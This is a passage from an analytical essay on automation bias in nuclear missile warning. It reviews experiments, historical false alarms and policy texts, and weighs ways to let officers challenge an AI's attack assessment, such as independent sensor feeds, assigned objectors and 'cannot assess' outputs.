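The same article quotes an explanation from Skitka and colleagues, who studied automation in aviation. They argued that an automated cue makes people less likely to look for other evidence or to think through all the evidence they have. If they are right, giving duty officers a direct sensor display beside the machine's assessment would not be enough, because the assessment would make them less inclined to consult the display. The captain's adviser on the Vincennes similarly neglected his own read-out, although he was relying on a colleague's report, not an automated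 cue.

### Future officers and the general public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment with 236 future officers, all cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After each answer, an adviser offered an opinion, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been tested extensively or was still in testing, and whether it was right.

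Their comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university, taken from an earlier survey with the same task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) conducted that survey with 9,000 adults in nine countries and reported it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

The cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These percentages understate the problem because the totals include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

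The public had more reason than the cadets to take advice, because they identified only 52 per cent of aircraft correctly in practice rounds, hardly better than guessing between two answers, while the cadets managed 77 per cent. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill at the task probably does not fully explain it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military training and education in AI helped, but acknowledge that their study cannot prove this. The cadets were also all volunteers from an American academy, and they took the test three years after the public did.

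Cadets changed 6.5 per cent of their answers after advice from an AI and 6.1 per cent after advice from a human. The matched public changed 12.1 per cent after AI advice and 11.1 per cent after human advice. Neither difference was statistically significant. If a machine's conclusion were especially hard to resist, the gap should have been larger. The result supports the alternative explanation that any early conclusion can mislead, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

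The description of the adviser mattered more to the cadets. They changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6 per cent when told that it was still being tested. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible as long as the description is accurate. But software in the warning system would always come with official certification, even in situations for which nobody had tested it.

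Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they interpret as algorithm aversion, an unwarranted distrust of machines. In missile warning, such distrust could lead officers to dismiss a real attack. But the result may have a simpler explanation in how trials were counted. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, one would expect about 524 trials with advice. The analysis includes 516, so it appears to count trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

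In Horowitz and Kahn's larger survey, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little experience relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those with the most. An officer who has had only a short introduction to a new system might therefore be more likely to trust it too much than one who has had none. The evidence about real experts is limited, however, because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly, according to Kahn and colleagues.

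### More reviewers of the same result

A warning conference brings in more people partly in the hope that one of them will notice a mistake. *Check the box!*, a study of software for selecting job applicants, describes a test of this idea in a flight simulation, where crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

Suppose each person accepts wrong advice 57 per cent of the time. If two people checked it independently and either could stop the mistake, both would accept it only 32 per cent of the time. Crews that do no better than one person must therefore be making the same mistakes, or one member's doubts are not changing what the crew does.

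This finding applies most directly to a conference in which staff at every post read the same fused assessment. Reviewers with their own evidence may still be useful. The officers who doubted NORAD's display in November 1979 had direct sensor data, an advantage that two people relying on the same instruments would lack.

An experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results* can be used to estimate how much weight a single approval might deserve. Participants chose between two manoeuvres with advice from an automated aid. They followed the aid in 75.3 per cent of the trials where it was right and 56.6 per cent of those where it was wrong. They rejected wrong advice more often than correct advice, so they were not following the aid blindly.

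Dividing the first rate by the second gives the strength of an approval, as defined earlier:

75.3% ÷ 56.6% = 1.33

In the earlier crisis example, a fused report of an attack warranted a probability of at most about 91 per cent. One approval with a strength of 1.33 would raise that to about 93 per cent, while one with a strength of 10 would raise it to about 99 per cent. The participants were not duty officers, so the figure only illustrates how people can exercise some judgment and still add very little to the machine's conclusion.

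### Accountability and practice

*Check the box!* reports that automation bias decreased in flight simulations when participants were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In another simulation, participants who were told about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than those who weren't.

Duty officers are already accountable, but perhaps not for both kinds of error. Under STRATCOM's rules for theatre warning, for example, missing a missile is more serious than making a false report. An officer responsible mainly for missing nothing has a reason to accept the machine's warning. The flight simulations suggest that the benefit of accountability depends on holding people responsible for accuracy itself.

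Seeing the AI fail during training had the largest effect in Tao's experiment. Among participants who had seen it fail once, the launch rate was 9.1 per cent, almost the same as without any AI. However, the AI overrated a low-risk crisis in both training and the final test, so participants may have learned to recognise that particular mistake without becoming more careful in general. A new kind of mistake, such as counting one missile as ten, might still have misled them.

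People could also learn too much distrust from one failure. Tao's main comparison used a wrong warning, so it doesn't show whether the same participants would have rejected a correct warning that looked implausible. Training for duty officers would need to measure responses to both kinds of warning.

Good software makes such training more important. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Tao's participants had only four good experiences with the AI, while an officer might have had years of them.

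### Judging first, and reading the machine's reasons

Kahn and colleagues required every participant to answer before receiving advice, and participants rarely switched to a wrong answer. The radiologists, who saw the suggestion before they rated, made many more errors when it was wrong. This fits the prediction that an early machine assessment does more harm than a late one, but the tasks and participants differed, and neither experiment compared the two orders directly. People who have already answered may also keep their answer out of stubbornness, which would help when the machine is wrong but hurt when it is right.

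Explanations are a less reliable remedy. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants who used a more transparent version of the aid followed its wrong advice in 60.6 per cent of trials, compared with 51.3 per cent for those who used the ordinary version. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out an effect. Its data were only about twice as likely if transparency made no difference as if it did.

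Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that helps explain why transparency doesn't always help. The most effective designs encouraged people to think critically about the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that were simplistic or took a lot of mental effort could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. An officer with only two minutes might assume an assessment is sound because it comes with a detailed explanation. A list of the sensors that had detected nothing would give the officer something to check.

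A language model could present its assessment as fluent text, which might make the problem worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that confident language could make a result seem more certain than it is, but notes that the studies it covers did not test this directly. Conversations with language models can also shift people's political opinions.

Political persuasion is only a limited comparison for missile warning, because a user can instruct a model to win a political argument, and warning software would have no such task. Voters also have no radar display that can contradict the argument. Well-written text might still sway officers, but political persuasion is not a basis for estimating how often they would accept a false assessment.

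### Simulating the president

If an assessment passes the lower conferences, the president has to act on it. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at a peace institute in Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation of that moment called the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries the president's launch codes. According to ISPR's *’15 minutes to save the world’*, they based it partly on interviews with former officials. The participant takes the oath as president, then learns of approaching missiles and has minutes to decide whether to retaliate before the missiles destroy the American silos.

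Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (SGS) says the researchers recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington and collected data between September and December 2021. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles summarizes an interview in which Weiner said that two-thirds of the participants launched nuclear weapons, even when warned of uncertainty or a possible false alarm, and that they often escalated the conflict.

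That proportion alone does not show whether the participants took the warnings into account. Suppose one group received a confident assessment and another group of the same size received a doubtful one. If 90 per cent of the first group and 44 per cent of the second launched, the overall rate would be about two-thirds, and the doubt would have greatly reduced launches. If two-thirds of each group launched, the overall rate would be the same, but the doubt would have had no effect. Only the second result would suggest that the participants were approving whatever assessment they received.

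For *Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of the participants' actions and interviews in a research archive, which might help to settle the point. The archive entry lists no related publication. In a Princeton SGS seminar notice, the researchers describe the work as one experiment and two controlled observations, and say it calls into question whether a president would decide rationally under attack.

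Global Zero, a campaign to eliminate nuclear weapons, supported the project. Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* describes the simulation's debut before officials and security experts in 2020. Richard Burt, a former arms negotiator, said that people "come out a changed person". Such reactions suggest that the simulation conveys some of the pressure on a president, but they don't show what the officials decided.

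Riles also reports Weiner's observation that people in a crisis fall back on learned language and institutional habits, and protect military assets ahead of human lives. A machine's assessment or an officer's briefing could encourage this if it began with the threat to the silos.

### The list of options

The options that advisers present can change a leader's choice even if the assessment stays the same. In a survey experiment by Weiner, people chose among nuclear strikes with different death tolls, and some also had an explicit option not to launch. More people declined to launch when they had that option, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Weiner said that these additional people would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties. They apparently wanted to avoid a launch but did not think to ask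 for an option they had not been offered.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) tested how people responded to having more strikes to choose from. In autumn 2024, 2,957 American adults read about an invented ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. They could continue the war and lose a stated number of American soldiers, or end it with a nuclear strike on a city. Half of the participants were offered a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and the others were offered one that would kill two million. Everyone then chose again, this time with both strikes available.

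| First choice offered | Support for any nuclear strike at first | Support with both strikes available |
|---|---|---|
| Ground war or a strike killing 100,000 | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| Ground war or a strike killing two million | 27.6% | 40.0% |

Adding the smaller strike made nuclear use acceptable to people who had rejected the larger one. Overall support hardly changed when the larger strike was added to the smaller one (first row), so it is unlikely that support rose in the second row simply because the researchers had asked twice.

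Before the study was published, Scientific American called the result a decoy effect, in which an inferior option makes another look better. The published article disagrees with that explanation. The larger strike did not make the smaller one more popular among people who had already considered the smaller one, and the article attributes the rise in the other group to comparison between the two strikes. In practice, a president who would refuse a very destructive strike might accept a smaller one if advisers offered it as a compromise.

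Support for the strike killing 100,000 people also depended on predicted American losses. It rose from 13.8 per cent when the description did not mention American deaths to 50 per cent when it predicted 40,000. A warning system that overstated the size of an attack might similarly influence a president by increasing the losses that a strike seemed to prevent. But the people in this survey were considering a first strike in a war that their country was winning, with no incoming missiles and no deadline.

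Daniel Post, who worked on this research, is a former nuclear strike adviser at STRATCOM. He told Scientific American that advisers could make nuclear use more likely "just by listing different options". His experience gives the opinion some weight, but it is a general judgment about how people choose, based largely on the surveys, and not an account of how a president behaved in a particular briefing.

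### From volunteers to duty officers

Horowitz and Kahn argued in 2023 that ordinary people could stand in for military personnel in aircraft identification, because there was no reason to expect the two groups to perform the task differently. The later study of cadets weakens that argument, since the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The results for experienced radiologists also weaken it. Trained duty officers would therefore probably accept fewer false assessments than Tao's participants, of whom 68 per cent reported no relevant expertise and only 9 per cent had a military affiliation. But cadets have never worked in a warning centre, and the Patriot crews of 2003 had been trained to trust the machine.

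The launch rates themselves are weak evidence of what real leaders or officers would do. In Tao's control group, three of 34 people started a nuclear war even though the warning signs were mild and no AI had advised it. They may have misread the signs or not taken the exercise seriously. Rates also vary between surveys. Scientific American describes a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino in which about 56 per cent of Americans supported a strike killing 100,000 Iranians to save 20,000 soldiers. In the 2024 survey, support was lower even when the strike would save twice as many. Differences between groups within one experiment are more trustworthy, because the same artificial conditions apply to everyone.

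Behaviour in a real crisis could differ from Tao's results in either direction. Tao expects that officers might make more effort to check an assessment when a mistake could kill millions, and that senior decision-makers may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But stress and time pressure generally increase automation bias, and a real system might analyse thousands of indicators, too many for anyone to review by hand, whereas Tao's participants had only 25 and could read them all.

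The machines in the experiments also have unusual track records. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, and in Tao's, the AI had a record of only four crises. Duty officers have a much longer record to judge by. Their software may have correctly identified thousands of foreign test launches and short-range missiles, but every report of an attack on North America has been false. An officer could reasonably trust the software's identification of a missile and still doubt that an attack was under way. A single fused score would make that distinction harder to apply, because the officer could not tell which part of the judgment had produced it.

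## Ways to keep the assessment open to challenge

An officer who may object to a machine's assessment, but has nothing to compare it with, can only approve it or guess. A usable challenge has four conditions:

- Somebody has evidence that did not pass through the model.
- That person has time to read it before the conference must act.
- That person has the authority to object.
- The objection changes what the conference hears.

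In November 1979, officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command met all four conditions. In 1988, Captain Carlson of the USS Sides had good evidence about the Iranian airliner but kept it to himself, so it had no effect. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire but had little evidence and about a minute to decide. If each condition held 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold 41 per cent of the time.

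### Sensor feeds that bypass the model

Engineers could supply independent evidence by sending sensor data to several command posts without passing it through the model. The history of 1979 and 1980 supports this proposal more strongly than the others. In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025) also argues that leaders should always be able to check an AI's conclusions against independent sources.

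Checking a direct feed takes almost no time if officers watch it on every shift. If they open it only in an emergency, they have to remember what a normal display looks like before they can recognise an abnormal one.

Even a direct feed passes through some software. If a learned filter at the satellite ground station discards a faint launch, that launch will be missing from both the fused assessment and the direct display. A direct display of 200 tracks would also need a program to count them. Higgins advises that warning systems should still work without AI, so one solution is to keep the older signature-matching software running and have it send its own count to a second screen. It might miss more faint rockets than the model would, but its mistakes would have different causes.

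Higgins also suggests using several models trained on different data. This would protect against bad training examples but not against a faulty sensor, because every model would receive the same false readings.

The feed could also go unused, like the altitude read-out in front of the air-defence adviser on the Vincennes. Or it could fall out of date. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater found that a typical upgrade to the warning computers took five to seven years, and a second display that officers seldom needed would be an easy place to save money.

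### Showing disagreement between sources

A display could list each sensor's finding beside the fused score, or in place of it. To be useful, it would have to distinguish a radar that has searched and found nothing from one that cannot yet detect the missiles.

The difference is large for the sensors in the earlier example, which report 99 per cent of real attacks and give one false report in 1,000 harmless occasions. In a crisis with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, a satellite report alone warrants a probability of about 50 per cent. If the missiles are still below the radar's horizon, its silence changes nothing. If a working radar should be detecting them and isn't, then

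(1/1,000) × 990 × (0.01 / 0.999) = about 0.01 to 1, or 1 per cent

Good fusion software would make the same calculation. But an officer who received only the result, 1 per cent, would not know that a satellite was reporting an attack, and would have no reason to ask whether the enemy had jammed the radar.

Officers could read a short row of sensor findings in seconds, but the evidence that this would help them is indirect. In June 1980, officers distrusted the warning partly because different posts had different numbers. The review by Romeo and Conti found that designs that encouraged people to verify a result worked best. Neither the incident nor the review tested such a display in a warning centre.

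Disagreement between sensors could also become so common that officers stop noticing it. If one in five of the 1,622 missile display conferences in 1979 had begun with such a disagreement, officers would have seen more than 300 that year without a single attack. A list of sensors would also not supply the political and military context that, according to Agahi, AI systems may lack.

### A human judgment before the machine's

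Under this proposal, the duty officer would look at the sensor data and record a judgment before the machine's assessment appeared. Officers at each post would do this separately, before hearing one another's views, because a colleague's early opinion can also anchor their judgment.

The experiments with cadets, who answered before receiving advice, and radiologists, who did not, give this proposal only tentative support.

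Holding back the machine's result for 30 seconds would use less than 2 per cent of a 30-minute missile flight and about 6 per cent of an eight-minute one. Software could spend those seconds checking its own result, so not all of the delay would be lost time. But the cadets were judging one aircraft at a time. Thirty seconds might be long enough to notice that a radar was blank but far too short to judge whether there were 20 missiles or 200.

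Officers under pressure might enter "unsure" every time, which would protect them from blame but give the conference no information. Analysts could still use the written record afterwards to count how often the machine had turned a correct judgment into a wrong one, and how often it had done the reverse.

### An assigned objector

A conference could give one officer the job of arguing that the assessment is wrong. This would give the officer authority to object and remove some of the blame for disagreeing. Carlson might have spoken up if his orders had required him to report any evidence against the identification. On the Vincennes itself, one officer suggested that the aircraft was a commercial flight, but this changed nothing. The commander would therefore have to answer the objection before making his confidence statement, and the exchange might take a minute.

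An officer who objects to everything soon stops carrying any information. The strength of an objection is

chance that he objects when the assessment is false ÷ chance that he objects when it is correct

which equals 1 for an officer who always objects. If he objects to 90 per cent of false assessments and 20 per cent of correct ones, the strength is 4.5. In the earlier crisis example, where a fused report warranted at most about 91 per cent, his objection would lower that to about 69 per cent. Pointing to a working radar with nothing on it would lower it to about 9 per cent. The role therefore matters less than the evidence that comes with it, and an objector who has only the fused assessment is mostly performing a ritual. A rule that each objection must name a measurement that is missing or inconsistent would help.

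### "Cannot assess" as a valid answer

On 6 June 1980, NORAD immediately declared that it had no confidence in the numbers on the other posts' screens, and the incident went no further than a missile display conference. This declaration was close to an official "cannot assess", and it settled the question of sensor validity without anyone having to make up a probability of attack.

Software can do something similar by abstaining when an event is too unlike its training examples or its score falls in a middle range. Imagine a classifier that makes 20 errors in 1,000 routine events, 16 of them among the 50 events it scores with least certainty. If it abstains on those 50, it makes four errors in the remaining 950, and its error rate falls from 2 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. People then have to judge the 50 hard cases, which takes as long as it would without the software.

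A real attack could involve new missiles, jamming and damaged sensors, so the software might abstain on almost all of it. The officers would then lose the software's help when they most needed it, with little practice at working alone. An enemy might also try to make the software abstain.

Someone would have to decide in advance how to respond to a "cannot assess" result. Under the alert rule introduced after the June alarms, that result would have kept the bomber crews in their quarters unless data arrived directly from the sensors. A different rule could let it justify starting engines but never launching missiles.

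### Separating assessment from response

The proposal to separate judging an attack from responding to it came out of a dispute about management. By 1980, Strategic Air Command operated the warning sensors, another Air Force command ran the communications and electronics, and NORAD interpreted the results. Hart and Goldwater wanted one commander to manage all the equipment, and Strategic Air Command, which also controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, was an obvious candidate. They recommended consolidating the management but keeping the two tasks separate. Since this view rested on intuition, they asked the defense secretary to report back by March 1981.

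An independent assessor is plausibly useful because a commander who expects to lose his missiles on the ground has reason to want an early answer, and may interpret doubtful data as the attack his plans anticipate. The assessor has the authority to reject that interpretation. On 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD about the missiles on its screen and learned in a short call that NORAD had no sign of a launch.

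In November 1979, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon corrected NORAD, rather than the reverse. Dividing responsibility for the assessment therefore works best when both sides can see the evidence. If both commands rely on one fused result, the responsibility is still formally divided, but the division adds no independent check.

Missile defence complicates the arrangement because NORAD's commander also helps plan Golden Dome. The senators were thinking of nuclear retaliation, but an officer responsible for shooting missiles down also has reason to prefer a quick answer. The same principle could apply to software, with the assessment coming from a program that describes the attack but makes no recommendation. The simulated adviser in Tao's experiment did both.

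### The danger of too much doubt

These measures could delay recognition of a real attack. Allowing 30 seconds for a first human judgment, 15 for reading the sensor list and 60 for an objection would take 105 seconds, or about 6 per cent of a 30-minute flight but 22 per cent of an eight-minute one. An attacker who knew that American officers were trained to look for faults might feed stray data into the system just before launching, so that they would lose time searching for a technical cause. Officers could also get into the habit of asking for one more check, especially after decades in which every warning of an attack was false.

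One counterargument is that a country can decide more slowly if enough of its forces can survive an attack. Submarines at sea can retaliate after the first warheads land, so a president who relies on them could take longer over the assessment and still deter an enemy. Higgins estimates that launching on warning may leave less than 20 minutes to decide, and argues that AI should create time for an accurate decision rather than rush it.

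Having forces that can survive an attack doesn't remove every need for speed, because early warning may still save the president, the command posts and the bombers. Those forces also have to stay hard to find. Shanahan warns that AI that could reliably locate submarines or mobile missile launchers could weaken confidence in retaliation and make a first strike more tempting. That could shorten the time to challenge an assessment, even if the AI were never installed in the warning system.

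A sensible compromise is to require stronger proof for irreversible actions than for reversible ones. Bomber crews could start their engines while officers were still arguing, since that step is reversible, but the procedure could require an answer to every objection before the president considers an irreversible step. Crews would sometimes run to their aircraft for false alarms, and an adversary might notice.

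### What testing can show

Testing could reduce the need for challenges by proving that the software is seldom wrong, but it would take a great many trials. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 trials without an error, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. At the 1979 rate of 1,622 conferences a year, an error rate just under that limit would still mean one or two errors a year. The testers would need 30,000 trials without an error to support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the figure assumed earlier for fusion software. If one of those trials produced an error, they could support only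 a rate below about 1 in 6,300.

The trials also have to be independent. Engineers can easily produce 3,000 simulated attacks by taking 30 scenarios and varying the noise 100 times in each. If all the variations of a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the test provides little more information than 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10 per cent.

False reports and missed attacks need separate counts, because 3,000 harmless events don't test whether the software would recognise an attack. Retraining also changes the software, so the old version's results no longer strictly apply.

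Routine launches provide plenty of real data, but they mostly involve one or a few missiles, with undamaged sensors and no attempt at deception. Software could assess every one correctly and still miscount 200 missiles launched together. Simulated attacks can include large numbers of missiles, jamming and destroyed radars, but only in the forms their designers imagine. A model trained and tested on the same simulator may also learn quirks that no real attack would share.

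Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that developers may have to use physical models of rocket combustion to simulate the signatures of new missiles. They wanted rigorous tests against corrupted and deceptive data before any deployment, followed by continuous checks, but judged that methods for testing military AI were at a very early stage. In 2025, Shanahan wrote that no model or simulation could capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and called exercises "crucial, yet insufficient".

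Trainers could plant false machine assessments in exercises and count how many the officers accept. If a team rejected all 30 false assessments in a test, the trainers could conclude that it would accept fewer than about one in ten under similar conditions. They would also have to include correct assessments, because a team that rejected everything would get the same score.

Such exercises need equipment that cannot send anything to the live system. Hart and Goldwater report that NORAD opened a test facility in September 1980 that was electrically and physically separate from Cheyenne Mountain. The officers would know they were in an exercise, which is a weakness, but surprising them on the live system would recreate the conditions of November 1979.

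### What the rules require

Public rules on human control mostly concern the decision to use nuclear weapons, though a few also mention the information behind it. The broadest American wording is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which ChinaTalk quotes. The review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or end nuclear use. That covers attack assessments, because they inform such decisions.

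The commitment may have been intended more narrowly than it is worded. Chris McGuire, who suggested a commitment of this kind while at the White House in 2021, says that "the issue is really in the employment decision-making". He recalls that defence officials found his idea odd and it got into the review almost because they had more pressing concerns. It is therefore doubtful that anyone settled whether using a learned model at NORAD would comply with the commitment.

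Congress used narrower language in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to execute the president's decisions on nuclear use. This policy covers carrying out an order but does not cover assessing an attack.

Governments have also dropped the broader wording when they needed agreement. According to Shanahan, an early American draft of a political declaration on military AI included the phrase about "informing and executing", but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. In November 2024, China and the United States affirmed only the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and a computer could produce the entire assessment without breaching that statement.

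In December 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) went further, demanding "human control and oversight" over the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", including those that use AI. This covers attack assessment if assessment counts as part of those systems. American doctrine, as Shanahan describes it, suggests that it does, because it includes monitoring the situation among the functions of nuclear command and control. The Assembly also expressed concern in the preamble about automation bias, misleading outputs and "induced distortions in decision-making environments". But its most specific request to nuclear-armed states is that their systems should not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, which again concerns the decision rather than the assessment.

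Assembly resolutions don't bind states, and every nuclear-armed state either opposed this one or abstained, as Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia also opposed a second, more general resolution on military AI.

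Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the second resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first such meeting under UN auspices. The Assembly also put AI in nuclear command on the agenda of its 2026 session. The Tribune's *Universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable* reports that in October India told the Assembly's disarmament committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". India's wording is as narrow as that of the Chinese and American statements.

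The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was another possible forum. The 2025 resolution had called for common understandings at meetings of treaty members, but the conference ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports.

Even if all these texts covered assessment, none would guarantee that an officer could effectively challenge an assessment. A duty officer who approves a fused score after five seconds is in the loop and has authority, but the rules do not guarantee him independent evidence, time to read it or a hearing for his objections. The 2025 resolution does call on nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put human control into practice and to describe their measures voluntarily. A government could respond, without revealing a detection threshold, by stating that at least two command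 posts receive sensor data independently of the model and that the warning commander must answer any objection based on that data.
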